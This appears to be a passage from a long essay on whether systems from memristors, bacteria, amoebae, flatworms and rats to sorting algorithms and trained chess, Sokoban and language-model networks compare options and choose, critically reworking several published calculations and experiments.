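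Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can have genuine agency, though being in Class III isn't enough. Their example of Class II is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. In a simulation with a regularly varying voltage, its current repeated the same loop. They then added a mechanism that slowly adjusted the component's sensitivity, somewhat as a sensory receptor adapts. The loop drifted over time, which put the component in Class III. The equations for all of these systems can be deterministic, so determinism doesn't rule out agency on this account.

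The treatment of thermostats is less clear. Kagan and colleagues put an ordinary on/off thermostat in Class I, even if it adjusts its threshold. But we can't recover the temperature from knowing that the heating is on, so the thermostat doesn't fit their definition of Class I. They also list "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although bang-bang control is another name for on/off control. Memory might explain the difference. If a thermostat turns the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C, the heating may be on or off at 20°C, depending on whether it was already on. The model they simulate doesn't clarify the difference, because it switches between two settings at fixed intervals regardless of its input.

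A deeper problem is that the line between Classes II and III depends on how we describe a system. A memristor belongs to Class II because its internal state changes under a fixed law. But we can describe a Class III system in the same way, by counting its current rule T as part of its state and treating G as part of a fixed law. The adaptive memristor's equations never change either. This dependence on description is awkward for Kagan and colleagues, who reject Abel and colleagues' claim that agency depends on a frame of reference.

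If we accept the usual description, a chess program with fixed scoring is at most in Class II, however many moves it compares. The condition then requires a system to adapt, which is different from requiring it to choose. For example, a woman whose habits and preferences stayed fixed for an afternoon could still read a menu and choose the soup.

### Why comparing options requires copies

The most demanding of these accounts comes from physics. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require an agent to do three things:

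1. build a model of the world;
2. use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions;
3. reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility.

One example is someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. If the chance of rain is 0.8, getting wet is worth −10, and the exercise is worth +5, then walking has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. The person does the same calculation for the bus and picks the option with the higher expected utility.

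This is close to Drescher's choice machine. Adlam and colleagues are neutral on whether the process is deterministic. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it reacts to the temperature without modelling anything, but a chess program plausibly does, if a model of the board counts as a model of the world.

Both modelling and comparing require copies. To build a model, an agent has to copy information from its surroundings while leaving the surroundings as they were. To compare two actions, it has to start from the same model twice. An ordinary computer does this so easily that nobody notices, but quantum theory doesn't allow a system to copy an arbitrary unknown state. This is the no-cloning theorem, and a short argument shows why it holds. Write |0⟩ and |1⟩ for two distinguishable states of a particle, and suppose a machine copies both correctly:

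|0⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩

A particle can also be in a combination, |0⟩ + |1⟩ (leaving out a constant). Quantum evolution is linear, meaning the result for a combination is the combination of the results. The machine therefore produces |0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩. Two separate copies would be (|0⟩ + |1⟩)(|0⟩ + |1⟩), which also contains |0⟩|1⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩, so the machine fails to copy the combination.

Adlam and colleagues consider several ways around this. An agent could take the state out of its surroundings instead of copying it, but its model would then describe something no longer there. It could make approximate copies, but they argue that these aren't accurate or general enough. Even with unlimited perfect copies, the agent could simulate every action but couldn't reliably carry out the best one, because no linear process can compare the actions and act on the result in every case.

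A chess program can use a single board by trying a move, recording the score and taking the move back. This generally wouldn't work for the quantum agent, because recording information about an unknown quantum state usually disturbs it.

The result applies only to systems that are quantum throughout, where nothing in the system or its surroundings singles out a set of stable states that the system could copy. Large objects normally have such states, which is why brains and computers can copy information. The result also doesn't apply to weaker kinds of agency that involve no comparison.

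Within those limits, the result separates determinism from the inability to choose. An isolated quantum system evolves deterministically, but it can't choose because it can't copy, which a deterministic chess program can do. The result also creates a difficulty for theories that trace free will to quantum events in the brain. Adlam and colleagues argue that proponents of such theories have to identify which parts of the brain do the copying and explain what the quantum events contribute once those parts are in place.

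## Experiments on animals, cells and regenerating tissue

An animal that compares two actions has to represent both before it acts, and recordings of brain activity in rats seem to show them doing this. The evidence is harder to interpret in flies and single cells, and hardest in flatworms, where the selection would have to happen among genes.

### Rats at a junction

When a rat reaches a junction in a maze, it sometimes stops and looks back and forth, and sometimes carries on as if it had already decided. Psychologists in the 1930s called the pausing "vicarious trial and error", implying that the rat was thinking about the future. *Vicarious trial and error* (Redish, 2016) connects this observation with a discovery about the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation.

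The discovery relied on place cells, neurons that each fire mainly when the animal is in one particular place. By recording many of them at once, researchers can decode a rat's location. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, did this with rats on T-shaped mazes. As a rat made its decision, the decoded location moved ahead of its body, down one path and then the other. It was ahead of the rat more than behind it, so the cells weren't just replaying the path the rat had taken. Johnson (2008) adds that these forward shifts coincided with the pausing and looking, and depended on the task and the rat's experience.

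Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found a faster and more regular version. The cells alternated between representing two upcoming paths, one per cycle, at eight cycles a second. This is good evidence that a rat represents more than one option, which is part of what Drescher requires of a choice machine. It doesn't suggest that the rat's future is physically open, since a deterministic mechanism could alternate in the same way.

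It is less clear whether the rat compares the paths. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation grew stronger as rats approached the decision point but didn't appear to directly control which path they took. The hippocampus might keep track of both paths whether or not the rat is deciding anything.

Other parts of the brain may compare the alternatives. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* describes recordings from both regions while rats performed a memory task. In the part of the hippocampus recorded, 35 to 38 per cent of cells fired much more on either left-hand or right-hand trips, as did 21 to 24 per cent in the prefrontal cortex. Activity in both regions predicted the rat's choice well above chance, even on the stretch of track that both trips shared. Fast sequences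 of activity in the hippocampus covered the alternatives, while those in the prefrontal cortex predicted the coming choice.

There is also some evidence that rats evaluate their options. Matthijs van der Meer and Redish report in *Covert Expectation-of-Reward in Rat Ventral Striatum at Decision Points* (2009) that cells that fire when a rat gets food also fire at the junction. Rats with damage to the hippocampus pause and look around less, and they make worse choices. Together, these findings make it likely that rats compare their options, although nobody has tracked a comparison from start to finish.

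A rat doesn't pause on every run through the maze, so if cognition required a comparison before every act, the same rat would be cognitive on some runs and not on others. As with perception and memory, the requirement makes more sense applied to the whole animal than to each act.

### Flies with nothing to turn towards

Alexander Maye, Björn Brembs and colleagues looked for variation in behavior that no stimulus could explain. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), they attached fruit flies to a device that measured how hard each fly tried to turn. Some flies saw only a blank white screen, so nothing in view could prompt a turn, but they kept trying to turn.

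The flies' turns came in clusters separated by long gaps, and this pattern looked similar over short and long periods. If the chance of a turn were the same at every moment, the gaps between turns would instead follow an exponential distribution. Further tests pointed to a nonlinear system, in which small differences in the brain's state can grow into large differences in behaviour.

Brembs interprets this in *Towards a Scientific Concept of Free Will as a Biological Trait* (2011). He thinks brains evolved to produce behaviour that varies in a way between strict determination and pure chance, partly because such variation helps animals escape predators.

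The experiment shows that the stimulus doesn't determine what the fly does. But the fly's whole state might still determine it, because deterministic equations can produce equally irregular sequences. The pattern in the turns isn't evidence of selection either, since a clock's movements are also orderly. And with only a blank screen to look at, the fly has no reason to turn one way rather than the other.

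In 1991 Reinhard Wolf and Martin Heisenberg heated tethered flies whenever they tried to turn in one direction, and the flies learned to favour the other. Like Thorndike's cats, the flies varied their behaviour and kept what worked, which provides the missing standard.

### A cell that seems to toss a coin

*Stentor roeselii* is a single-celled, trumpet-shaped pond organism. It anchors itself to a surface and sweeps food into its mouth with tiny beating hairs called cilia. Early in the twentieth century, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings irritated it repeatedly and reported that it first bent away, then reversed its cilia, then contracted, and finally let go and swam off. Researchers in the 1960s failed to reproduce this sequence, but they had used a different species that spends much of its time swimming.

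Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena repeated the work with the right species in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote* (2019). They squirted plastic beads at the cells and filmed the responses. Individual cells varied a lot, but overall the responses tended to follow Jennings's order. The choice between contracting and detaching was consistent with a fair coin toss.

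Choices that are "consistent with" a fair coin may still be biased. With 50 observations, a coin that lands heads only 40 per cent of the time would pass a standard test for fairness about three times in four. Even if the odds were equal, that would not show that chance is at work inside the cell, because unmeasured differences in its chemistry might determine each choice.

The order of the responses makes sense, because bending takes little effort and detaching means giving up a feeding place. That suggests a standard, but the experiment didn't test whether cells that follow the order feed or survive better than cells that don't.

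### Whether every act must be non-random

The bacterium *E. coli* raises the same question about chance more sharply, because researchers understand how it steers. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland abruptly moved swimming *Salmonella*, which steer in much the same way, from one uniform concentration of a chemical to another. Since the concentration was the same at both ends of each cell, a cell could detect the change only by comparing the present with the past. The bacteria tumbled less for a while when an attractive chemical increased, and more when it decreased.

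In 1986, Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Howard Berg measured how *E. coli* compares chemical concentrations over time. The cell compares roughly the last second with the three seconds before it. This requires a short memory, which the cell stores as chemical changes to its receptors. Because it compares concentrations at different times rather than possible actions, the bacterium is a situation-action machine with a memory.

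As a simplified example of how this produces steering, suppose a bacterium swims along a line at 20 micrometres a second, and each tumble is equally likely to leave it facing towards or away from food. If runs towards the food last 1.5 seconds on average and runs away from it last 1 second, the bacterium gains an average of 30 micrometres on each run towards the food and loses 20 on each run away. Ignoring the time spent tumbling, it moves towards the food at an average of 4 micrometres a second, although it never picks a direction.

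If every act had to be non-random, the new direction the bacterium takes after each tumble would not count as an act. The timing of its tumbles might not count either, because food only makes a tumble more or less likely at each moment. Yet the bacterium finds food far more reliably than it would by moving purely at random.

The requirement makes more sense when applied to the policy. A policy is non-random if the probabilities of the possible actions depend on the situation in a way that serves some goal. The bacterium's policy meets this condition even on a run that takes the bacterium the wrong way. We infer the policy from the pattern over many runs, but it is in place during each one.

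*Stentor* is a mixed case. If contracting and detaching are equally likely whatever has happened to the cell, its selection between those two is random. But when it meets beads, the cell usually tries milder responses before either of these, so the options it selects from depend on its situation. The coin-tossing device still fails, because nothing about the device's situation changes its odds.

### Amoebae crossing 100 micrometres

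Chis-Ciure and Levin put a number on this kind of steering, using K, their logarithmic comparison with blind search. Their example is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a soil amoeba that crawls towards a chemical called cyclic AMP. They calculate K as follows:

1. The amoeba has to travel L = 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length.
2. An amoeba with nothing to follow wanders at random. Its rate of spreading, D, is 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute.
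3. A blind search takes about L²/D, which is 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds.
4. An amoeba that follows the chemical takes about 100 seconds.
5. K is therefore between log₁₀150 and log₁₀200, or 2.18 to 2.30.

They point out that another common formula, L²/(2D), halves the blind time and lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00.

The 100 seconds is harder to accept. It implies a speed of 60 micrometres a minute, but Chis-Ciure and Levin also say that the amoeba moves by pushing out extensions of about 3 micrometres about every 15 seconds. At that rate the trip takes about 500 seconds, and K falls to about 1.5. Using the other formula as well lowers K to about 1.2, which makes the amoeba 15 to 20 times as efficient as blind search rather than 150 to 200 times.

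Even the lower figure mostly reflects crawling straight rather than choosing a direction. Suppose the amoeba starts in the middle of a channel 200 micrometres long, with the chemical's source at one end. A random walk takes about 22,500 to 30,000 seconds to reach the source, so K is about 1.7 for an amoeba that crawls there in 500 seconds. An amoeba that picks an end at random, crawls straight and turns round if it hits the wrong wall takes either 500 or 1,500 seconds, with an average of 1,000. Crawling straight therefore contributes about 1.4 to K, and knowing which way to go contributes only 0.3. That knowledge would contribute more in an open dish, where the amoeba could head in any direction.

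Starving *Dictyostelium* amoebae release cyclic AMP and follow it to one another, although Chis-Ciure and Levin describe the destination as a patch of nutrients. Gathering helps the amoebae survive, so there is still a standard of success, but it isn't finding food.

### Flatworms in barium

The flatworm calculation starts from an experiment by Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019), described in *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*. They kept flatworms in barium chloride, which blocks the channels that let potassium pass through cell membranes. Chis-Ciure and Levin report that about 83 per cent of the worms lost their heads within three days, and that by day 37 they had grown new heads that tolerated barium. But worms that then spent 30 days in fresh water lost their heads again within a day of returning to barium.

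Chis-Ciure and Levin treat the new head as the result of a search among patterns of gene activity:

1. About 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 known coding sequences were more or less active in the new heads.
2. Suppose that tolerance requires a change in just ten of them. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten from 2,700.
3. A worm has about 100,000 stem cells. If each one tries a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all takes 5.6 × 10²² rounds, or about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds.
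4. The worm takes 37 days, or about 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds.
5. K is therefore about 21.

The paper also calls this a "ten-billion-fold" saving, which must be a slip. A K of 21 means a saving of 10²¹, a hundred billion times larger, and the abstract gives the figure as "sextillion-fold".

Chis-Ciure and Levin regard the estimate as very conservative because the real solution probably involves more than ten genes. But the calculation also assumes that only one combination of ten works, and that nine correct changes are no help at all. Without those assumptions, K is much lower:

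| Assumption | Blind search | K |
|---|---|---|
| One combination of ten works, out of 2,700 genes | 6 × 10²⁷ seconds | 21 |
| Any ten of 50 useful genes will do | 6 × 10¹⁷ seconds | 11 |
| Each useful change helps, and the worm keeps it | 12.5 days | −0.5 |

In the last row, 100,000 cells can try every one of the 2,700 genes many times over in a single round. Ten rounds of 30 hours are then enough to find all ten changes, and the worm does worse than chance. But something would have to recognise each useful change and spread it through the body, just as something has to protect the typing monkey's correct letters, so this doesn't show that the worm is bad at searching. Still, K depends almost entirely on whether partial solutions help, and nobody knows whether they do.

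A more basic problem is that blind search may be the wrong comparison. When people move to high mountains, their bodies make more red blood cells and many of their genes become more or less active. Multiplying the possible combinations would give them an enormous K too, but their bodies are using an inherited response to low oxygen. Flatworms may never have encountered this much barium before, but other things disturb the flow of potassium, and the worms could have inherited a general response to that. Such a response would also beat blind search, so a large K is not evidence against this explanation.

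Levin's group has since repeated the experiment on individual worms. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, compared 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium with six intact worms. They also studied six worms that had regrown from tail pieces in plain water, because the 2019 experiment couldn't distinguish the effects of barium from those of regrowing a head.

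They found only 132 genes whose activity differed between the barium worms and the intact ones, and 42 of these also differed in the worms that had regrown without barium. If we choose ten genes from 132 instead of 2,700, K falls from 21 orders of magnitude to about 8. If we leave out the 42, it falls to about 6. The comparison is rough because the new experiment, though better controlled, used whole worms and the old one used heads, so a change confined to the head might have escaped notice.

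The worms also had similar solutions. Ten of the 12 grouped together by gene activity, and the other two may form a second group, although Kapsetaki and colleagues warn that two worms are too few to be sure. Living alone or with 29 others made almost no difference. The similarity could mean that very few solutions exist, as the original calculation assumes, or that every worm inherited the same response.

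Measuring a worm's gene activity kills it, so researchers can't track how that activity changes in one worm from day to day, and no one has seen a flatworm try a pattern of gene activity and reject it. The researchers also collected only worms that had fully regrown, although some had died in the barium. K is supposed to use the average cost of reaching the goal, and counting only successes makes that cost look lower.

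Chis-Ciure and Levin make another comparison that depends on how they measure. They say the flatworm looks about 22,000 steps ahead and the amoeba only one. For the amoeba, they take the third of a second that cyclic AMP needs to spread across it and divide it into steps of about that length. For the flatworm, they take a six-hour stage in the life of its stem cells and divide it into one-second steps. With six-hour steps, the flatworm would also look one step ahead. In any case, a process that takes six hours need not predict anything six hours ahead.

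A different flatworm experiment gives better evidence of alternatives. If researchers cut the head and tail off a normal worm, the middle grows one head. If they first briefly expose the worm to a drug that changes the pattern of voltages across its cells, it still looks normal and has one head, but when they cut it, the middle grows two. Later rounds of cutting continue to produce two-headed worms.

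So two worms with the same anatomy can grow into different shapes. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that the voltage pattern represents a body the worm doesn't yet have, and they offer this as a basic form of the representation that Adams requires. This is a reasonable description of the pattern's role, but the worm was carrying out a two-headed pattern that the experimenters had selected. A thermostat's dial also represents a temperature that the room doesn't yet have, and turning the dial doesn't make the thermostat compare temperatures.

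### Learning in cells and borrowed words

Some sceptics doubt the evidence for cognition in single cells altogether. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, a 2021 review by Loy and colleagues finds that experiments on associative learning (learning that two things go together) in single-celled organisms have clear limitations, and that other researchers have not fully replicated them. The organisms include *E. coli*, the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* and the pond organism *Paramecium aurelia*.

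A dispute about *Paramecium* shows how such experiments can go wrong. In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly dipped a wire coated with bacteria, their food, into a dish of the cells. Later the cells gathered around a clean wire, and she concluded that they had learned to associate the wire with food. Donald Jensen replied that bacteria left in the water would have attracted them anyway.

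Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that such experiments are difficult. They also cite the biologist Lars Chittka, who sees no clear line between simple learning and cognition and notes that the same neural circuits can support both. His point about the line is fair, but it doesn't address failed replications. If an experiment fails when someone repeats it properly, we have no evidence of either. The history of research on *Stentor* is a better reason for patience, since researchers dismissed Jennings's results for decades because of a test on the wrong species.

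The choice requirement doesn't depend on this dispute unless its defenders also require learning. Bacterial steering is among the best-understood behaviours in biology, and it would be selective even if no bacterium had ever learned an association.

The philosopher Carrie Figdor criticises the "freewheeling use of functional ascriptions", meaning the use of terms such as "decision" for very different organisms without regard to how their traits evolved. In her view, biologists should identify a cognitive function together with the evolved structures that carry it out. Bats and flies both have wings, for example, but they didn't inherit them from a shared winged ancestor, so studying one wing may tell us little about the other.

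Chis-Ciure and Levin reply with their usual test, that a cognitive description should lead to new discoveries. They add that their calculations don't ignore what the organism is made of, because they use measured properties of real cells, such as crawling speeds and membrane tension. The first reply doesn't settle whether a flatworm decides anything, because a comparison can suggest good experiments without being literally true. The second answers the charge of ignoring biology better than it answers the charge about evolution, since crawling speeds aren't evidence about a trait's ancestry.

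Figdor's objection is strongest against arguments that draw conclusions about one organism from evidence about another. Evidence that rats represent two paths is no reason to think that bacteria do. The objection is weaker against the claim that rats and bacteria both select. The three clauses describe what a system does and don't require a shared ancestor, just as bats and flies both fly though their wings evolved separately.

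## Experiments on sorting programs and trained networks

If the three clauses don't require a shared ancestor, researchers can look for selection in programs as well as in organisms. Levin says he experiments on sorting algorithms because they take only about six lines of code, so nobody can attribute a surprising result to an undiscovered mechanism, as they could with a cell. Neural networks are harder to study. Their builders can read every number in them but usually can't tell what the numbers do, so finding out whether a network compares options requires experiments on its internal workings.

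### Numbers that sort themselves

An ordinary sorting program moves all the numbers in a list. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, had each number run a rule of its own instead. This was meant as a simple model of an embryo, whose cells have to put the organs in order from head to tail. They call each number a cell, and they adapted three well-known algorithms:

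- In bubble sort, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller than that neighbour, or with its right neighbour if it is bigger.
- In insertion sort, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller, but only once everything to its left is in order.
- In selection sort, a cell has a target position, which starts at the far left. If the number there is bigger, the two swap. If it is smaller, the target moves one place to the right.

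Each list had 100 numbers in random order, and the results are averages over 100 runs. All three rules sorted the lists. Bubble sort took about 2,449 swaps, insertion sort 2,483 and selection sort 1,096. Bubble sort and insertion sort needed about as many swaps as their ordinary versions, and fewer steps overall if comparisons count as steps. Selection sort needed 11 times as many swaps as its ordinary version.

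The totals for bubble and insertion sort match a simple calculation, since each swap corrects exactly one pair of numbers. A list of 100 numbers contains 4,950 pairs, and in a random list half of them, or 2,475, are in the wrong order on average. A program that makes only swaps of this kind therefore needs about 2,475 of them, whether it uses one controller or a hundred cells.

### Getting past a broken cell

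Zhang and colleagues also broke some of the cells by "freezing" them, so that they never started a swap. Other cells could still swap with a movable frozen cell, but an immovable one stayed where it was. The table gives the average number of cells that were smaller than the cell before them when the sorting stopped.

| Rule and type of frozen cell | One frozen | Two frozen | Three frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
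| Bubble sort, movable | 0 | 0.8 | 2.64 |
| Selection sort, movable | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Bubble sort, immovable | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection sort, immovable | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

The distributed versions made fewer errors than the ordinary ones. The results for immovable cells follow from which swaps each algorithm allows. In bubble sort, a number can swap only with its neighbour, so an immovable cell blocks its path. The numbers on each side are sorted separately, which leaves the largest number on the left just before the immovable cell and the smallest on the right just after it, making about two errors per immovable cell. In selection sort, numbers can swap across the immovable cell, so only the number in that cell is out of place, which makes about one error.

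Zhang and colleagues were more interested in what happens along the way. James's iron filings can't move away from the magnet in order to reach it later. The ability to do this is called delayed gratification, and Zhang and colleagues measure it using "sortedness", the percentage of cells that are bigger than the cell before them (the first cell counts automatically). Whenever sortedness falls and then rises again, they calculate:

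D = (rise − fall) / fall

In bubble sort, D averaged 0.24 with no frozen cells, then 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. In insertion sort, it rose from 1.10 to 1.19. Zhang and colleagues argue that a program wandering at random would also go backwards sometimes, but wouldn't do so more with more obstacles. Selection sort had the highest scores of the three but showed no clear relation between D and the number of frozen cells. Its distributed version also scored lower than its ordinary one.

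However, sortedness can fall while a program is making steady progress. Suppose bubble sort starts with 2, 4, 1, 3:

| List | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 0 |

Sortedness falls by 25 points and then rises by 50, so D is 1. But every swap corrects a pair, and no shorter series of swaps would sort the list. Bubble and insertion sort swap only neighbours that are out of order, so by this count they never move further from the sorted list, whether or not any cells are frozen. This explains how bubble sort can score 0.24 with no obstacle to get around.

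Sortedness may be as reasonable a standard as the number of wrong pairs, but bubble sort delays gratification only by the first, and its cells use neither. Selection sort is the rule that does get past an immovable cell, yet it is also the one whose delayed gratification score doesn't rise with the number of obstacles.

### Clustering

Because each cell has its own rule, cells in the same list can follow different rules. Zhang and colleagues gave each cell one of two rules at random and tracked the proportion of cells whose neighbour followed the same rule. This proportion starts at about 0.5, rises during sorting, and returns to about 0.5 by the end because the final order depends only on the numbers.

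In a control to see how much of the rise was due to chance, each cell had one of two labels, but all the cells followed the same rule.

| Mixture | Highest clustering | Highest clustering in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The control peaks are above 0.5 because any fluctuating value peaks above its average. So the effect is an increase of 0.04 to 0.12 over the control, not the 0.15 to 0.22 you would get by comparing with 0.5. This smaller increase is still statistically significant.

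Zhang and colleagues considered whether speed could explain the clustering. If runners and walkers start a race mixed together, the runners will soon be near other runners, even if none of them is trying to stay together. Similarly, cells with a more efficient rule may reach their places first and end up side by side. To test this, they used lists in which each number from 1 to 10 appeared ten times, so that cells with equal numbers could stay together after sorting. The two mixtures that included selection sort, the most efficient rule, finished with clustering of 0.65 and 0.70. The mixture of bubble and insertion sort, which are about equally efficient, peaked early and at a lower value. Zhang and colleagues accept that speed can explain this.

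But it also suggests that clustering may "aim for" a particular value, such as 0.69. The evidence doesn't support that, because a quantity can settle at a value without anything aiming for it, as a pond's level does. The claim would have better support if the clustering returned to 0.69 after someone broke up the clusters.

### How deterministic the runs are

In an interview on tim.blog (2026), Levin calls the algorithms "fully deterministic" and says there is no randomness in them. That is true of the rules. The starting lists and the assignment of rules to cells are random, but these are inputs, and a deterministic program can have random inputs.

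In the distributed version, runs that start from the same list can differ. Each cell is a separate thread, a part of a program that runs alongside the others. The operating system and the Python interpreter divide processor time among the threads, and how they do this can depend on what else the computer is doing. This can change the order of swaps. The list 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 3, 1 if the first two cells swap first, or 3, 1, 2 if the last two do. Both routes lead to 1, 2, 3, but delayed gratification and clustering are measured during the sort, so the order of swaps can affect them.

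The rules and the current list don't determine the next list, although the complete state of the computer might. In List's terms, the list has more than one possible future at its own level of description. This doesn't help the program choose, because the timing of the threads is unrelated to which swap would be better.

Zhang and colleagues consider the backtracking especially significant because the algorithms contain no randomness, which people often assume a search needs to escape dead ends. Irregular timing could play the same role as randomness. It probably isn't needed for the backtracking, since the ordinary bubble and insertion sorts, in which a single controller makes every move, also showed more delayed gratification with more frozen cells. For clustering, the simplest check would be to rerun the mixtures with the cells taking turns in a fixed order.

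### Competencies that nobody coded

Levin said on tim.blog that the algorithms have competencies "you never coded", and he calls the clustering a "side quest" or an intrinsic motivation. He also suggests it may be free computation, since the program takes no extra steps to cluster its cells.

Brett Hall discusses these claims in *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3*, a March 2026 episode of his podcast ToKCast. He finds Levin's work on worms very interesting but considers the sorting research quite a departure from it. In the online forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, a listener, vladiim, argues that making each number act independently creates a new system, whose behaviour reveals nothing about the original algorithm. Patterns that emerge from simple local rules have also been familiar since John Conway's Game of Life in 1970.

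The objection is fair when applied to the clustering, which can occur only if different cells follow different rules. Levin emphasizes that students have used these algorithms for decades, which makes the result sound more surprising than it is, although he explains both changes in the Thoughtforms Life Podcast episode *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*. In the same episode, the neuroscientist Karl Friston suggests that each rule may simply have a different objective. The objection is weaker against delayed gratification, because the ordinary versions of the algorithms also scored above zero.

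Both sides agree that the behaviour follows from the rules (Zhang and colleagues write that "there is no magic here"), but they disagree about whether behaviour that nobody coded should be called a competency. No line of code specifies clustering, but that shows only that the programmers didn't plan it, and people often fail to foresee what their own rules imply, as Turing found with his machines. A competency also has to be useful, and clustering doesn't help to sort the list. Levin suggests that another observer might value it, but by that standard almost any side effect would be a competency, including the shadow of a rolling ball.

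Two control experiments would help to decide the matter:

1. Give every cell the same rule, but let half of them act twice as often. If the fast cells cluster about as much as the mixtures did, speed is enough to explain the clustering. If they don't, and mixtures still cluster after someone has matched the speeds of the two rules, Levin has found something that needs another explanation.
2. Write a program that repeatedly picks two neighbours that are out of order, at random, and swaps them. Give it the same frozen cells. If D rises as it did for bubble sort, the rise comes from how obstacles affect the measure and not from any strategy in bubble sort.

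Neither experiment would show that a cell chooses, because each cell, like the original sorting program, compares numbers and then acts without working out where its possible moves would lead.

### A chess network that looks ahead

Trained networks are better candidates, because they may have learned to compare options even though nobody programmed them to. Researchers usually look for this by training a probe, a simple program that predicts some fact from a network's internal activity. If a probe can predict the network's next few moves, the activity contains information about them. But the network might not use that information, so researchers also change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

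In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program that normally combines a network with a search through possible future moves. They turned off the search, so the network had to suggest a move from the position alone. They used puzzles in which the right first move depends on a later one, such as giving up a piece to deliver checkmate two turns later.

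For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position with a different best move. They then copied the network's activity for one square of the board from the altered position into the original. If this made the network much less confident in the right move, the activity for that square mattered. The square where the network's following move would land often mattered a great deal, even though that move was still a turn away. A probe could also identify the following move with 92 per cent accuracy in positions where the network rated a single line best.

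This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but weaker evidence of choice, because a system could follow one promising line without considering others. A follow-up by Diogo Cruz, *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025), reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. It also reports that the look-ahead varies a lot from position to position. So a network that outputs a move in a single pass may be doing some of what a choice machine does.

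### Routes in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull, so a careless push into a corner makes the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that learned the game by trial and error. "Model-free" means nobody gave the network a model of the game or a procedure for planning.

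For each square of the warehouse, Bush and colleagues' probes could read the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these directions map the network's planned route. When the researchers added activity that represented a different route, the player usually took that route, even when it was longer than the original, so the network acts on the plan it contains.

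The researchers also observed that the network plans by extending routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some puzzles it first plans a short route, then replaces it with a longer one when the short route turns out to be blocked. It also solves more puzzles when it has extra computing steps before its first move.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), by Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues, explains how a similar network abandons a route. When a planned route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. In earlier work, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network sometimes walks in circles before attempting a hard puzzle, which gives it more time to compute. The rats that paused at junctions may have been doing something similar.

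This is the clearest case of comparison in a trained network so far. The network represents a route, detects a problem with it and takes another route because of that problem, none of which requires an open future. The mechanism is quite unlike a person listing the pros and cons of each route, since the routes compete while the network is still building them.

### Choosing a rhyme

A language model writes one word at a time, so it could write the second line of a rhyming couplet and look for a rhyme only at the end. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They gave it a first line about a carrot that ended with "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended with "rabbit".

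Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, its internal activity represented both "rabbit" and "habit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended with "habit" instead. When they also inserted activity for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word about 70 per cent of the time.

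Suppressing "rabbit" is more informative than inserting a word. Insertion shows that the model will write towards a word it is given, but not that it normally supplies one itself. Suppressing "rabbit" changed the line, so the model was relying on that word. The new line ended with "habit", the other candidate, so "habit" was already available.

It is less clear whether the model compared the two words by considering where each would lead. It may have represented "rabbit" more strongly because carrots are associated with rabbits, without predicting what either line would say. That would be selection among represented options, but it wouldn't make the model a choice machine, which predicts the results of its options. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so their examples may not be typical.

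*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google, on the same couplet and found that it improvised rather than planning ahead. When writing code, it sometimes planned and sometimes didn't, even on similar tasks.

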